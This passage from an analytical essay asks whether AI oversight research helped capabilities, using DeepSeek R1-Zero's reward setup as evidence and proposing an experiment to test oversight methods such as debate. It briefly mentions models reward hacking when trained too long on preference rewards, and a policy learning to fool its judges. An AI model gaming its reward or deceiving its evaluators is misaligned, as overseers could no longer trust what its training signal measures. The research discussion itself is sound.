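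But *STaR* had appeared eight months earlier, and Uesato and colleagues credited it with the method. They also stressed that the method missed mistakes in reasoning. When training had used only final answers, 19.8% of the solutions with correct answers contained such a mistake, compared with 11.4% after training on worked solutions (the raters disagreed a good deal, so both figures are rough). Their best results came from learned reward models, so following their best recipe would have led a developer away from R1-Zero's. They advised using outcome feedback where a reliable and complete measure of success exists, and process feedback elsewhere.

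A critic could instead point to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a reward model on people's preferences. *Tulu 3* kept the RLHF objective when it replaced the reward model, and GRPO keeps the RLHF practice of penalising drift from a reference model. Alignment researchers helped develop RLHF, so both do owe something to their work. But that work was on human preferences, not verification, so the critic would need to make a different accusation.

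### Capability with the research and without it

An externality is a difference between two worlds. If C(t) is the capability of the best AI systems at time t on some fixed measure, the externality of oversight research is

$$E(t) = C_{\text{with research}}(t) - C_{\text{without research}}(t)$$

R1-Zero provides evidence only about the first term. Oversight research had taken place, and in early 2025 a model scored 77.9% on AIME 2024. If DeepSeek would have reached the same score by then even if nobody had ever worked on oversight, the externality on this measure is zero. If it would have reached only 70%, the externality is 7.9 points, but the training run would look the same in both cases.

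R1-Zero's gain of 62 points compares the model before and after training. It doesn't answer the question, because oversight research had already taken place when both scores were measured. The base model's 15.6% is therefore not an estimate of what DeepSeek could have done without that research.

The externality can also be temporary, if the research only made a method arrive sooner. It can even be negative. If oversight research led developers to spend months on process reward models that did not work at scale, it may have slowed them a little.

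Evidence about what would have happened without oversight research has to be indirect. The history of outcome rewards suggests that they would have developed in much the same way. Researchers in game playing, database queries and program synthesis all trained models on the verdicts of programmed checkers, with no apparent help from oversight research. The comments on *Quick thoughts on “scalable oversight” / “super-human feedback” research* include the argument that companies would develop better training signals anyway. This applies even more clearly to answer keys, which are cheap and easy to use.

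This evidence is not conclusive. Earlier papers show that others had the idea, but they don't show that DeepSeek got it from them. Oversight research could also have helped in ways that don't appear in citations, for example by making developers more willing to invest in post-training. But a critic who wants to assign blame has to give some reason to think that oversight research made a large difference, and R1-Zero's score does not provide one.

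### Is reading B too broad?

If every reward counts as verification, reading B applies to all reinforcement learning, and the accusation no longer singles anyone out. AlphaZero's wins and losses would be part of the case against oversight research, and so would a thermostat program rewarded for keeping a room at 20°C.

The best reply is that not every reward is a verdict on correctness. *Tulu 3* had to replace a preference model with another scorer because a preference model estimates how much people will like a response, not whether it is right. Rewards for tags or for consistent language don't check solutions either. A critic can therefore limit reading B to rewards that depend on whether a solution is correct. That excludes the thermostat, which isn't solving a stated problem, and perhaps chess. The remaining claim, that accurate verdicts are an especially powerful source of capability,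 is still meaningful, and oversight researchers do try to make verdicts more accurate.

This reply successfully defends reading B as a claim about capability, but not as an accusation. *Seq2SQL*, *CodeRL* and *STaR* all use verdicts on correctness, so the narrower category still includes plenty of work unrelated to oversight. To single out oversight research, the critic has to name verdicts that only it could supply. The natural answer is verdicts on tasks that have no answer key or reliable test and that people can't judge without help, which is reading C.

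### Reading C: tasks that people can't judge

R1-Zero hardly tests reading C, because its supervision relied on people who knew the answers, though the policy may have solved problems that most people can't.

R1's later training comes a little closer to supporting the accusation. For general requests, including creative writing, DeepSeek had no answer key, so it trained a reward model on 66,000 pairs of responses. In R1's final stage of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek used preference rewards for only the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because it had found that longer training on them could lead to reward hacking. By comparison, R1-Zero had trained on programmed rewards for 10,400 steps. R1's score on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general chat responses, still rose from 62.1% to 87.6% during that final stage, while its score on AIME 2024 rose by less than two points.

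These results fit the idea that the quality of feedback limits how far developers can train a model. *DeepSeek-R1* predicts that machines will surpass people on any task that a verifier can effectively evaluate, and that a lack of reliable feedback may hold back progress on other tasks. DeepSeek hopes that a more robust reward model will fill this gap. A capabilities developer therefore wants something that oversight researchers are trying to build, which supports reading C. But this doesn't show that oversight methods have provided it. People can also judge most chat responses without help, so even this part of R1's training did not include the tasks that Krueger had in mind.

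A direct test would need tasks that most people judge badly but whose answers experts have established and can withhold. Researchers could train copies of the same model with three sources of reward:

- people who judge the responses unaided,
- people who judge them with the help of an oversight method, such as a debate between two AI systems,
- the withheld answer key.

The number of judgments and the amount of computing power would have to be the same in each run. If the resulting models score U, A and K on new problems, the share of the possible gain that the oversight method recovers is

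$$\frac{A - U}{K - U}$$

With scores of 40%, 52% and 64%, for example, the method would recover half of the gap between the lowest and highest scores. If Reading C is right, the share recovered should be clearly above zero. It would count against Reading C if the share stayed near zero across several methods and subjects, or if the policy learned to fool the assisted judges as easily as the unaided ones.

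Even a clear success would leave some doubt, because experts could judge the experiment's tasks, unlike those that reading C is ultimately about. Such a success would also show only that an oversight method can make models more capable. Showing that it had done so in practice would require evidence that developers used the method and an estimate of what they would have achieved without it.

### How both sides can misuse the word "verifier"

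Zelikman and colleagues present STaR as a way to collect reasoning "without needing to check new rationales' correctness", while *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) describes the same procedure as "sampling and verification". Both descriptions are accurate because STaR checks the final answers but not the reasoning, so someone making a point about verification could quote either.

R1-Zero's success is evidence for the critics' view that accurate feedback in general makes models more capable. A defender of oversight research could cite its having "no verifier" to argue that work on verification does not, but R1-Zero lacked a verifier only in the narrow sense.

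A critic could argue that oversight researchers share responsibility for R1-Zero's gain because a verifier drove it and they develop verifiers. The claim that a verifier drove the gain is true only if the term is broad enough to include an answer matcher. Oversight researchers do develop some verifiers in that sense, but the conclusion requires that they developed or inspired R1-Zero's answer matcher. Answer matching is much older than their field, since teachers have long used it to mark tests from answer sheets.

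Both arguments fail if "verifier" keeps a single meaning. The narrow sense rules out the critic's claim that a verifier drove the gain, and the defender cannot say that R1-Zero had no verifier under the broad one. Under either meaning, people still have to find out who influenced DeepSeek and what would have happened without that influence.

| Claim | Main evidence | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| A: reasoning models needed learned verifiers | Only programs rewarded R1-Zero | False for at least one strong model |
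| A, weaker form: learned verifiers contributed | Gains reported by Uesato and colleagues and *Math-Shepherd*; reward models in *DeepSeekMath* | Likely for earlier models; probably small for R1-Zero, but unmeasured |
| B: training on verdicts makes models more capable | R1-Zero, STaR and CodeRL | Well supported where keys or tests exist |
| B, as an accusation: oversight research caused such training | Older work on games, queries and code; *STaR* | Little support, and no estimate of capability without the research |
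| C: better feedback on tasks that people can't judge makes models more capable | DeepSeek's short training on preference rewards and its call for better reward models | Plausible, but R1 hardly tests it |
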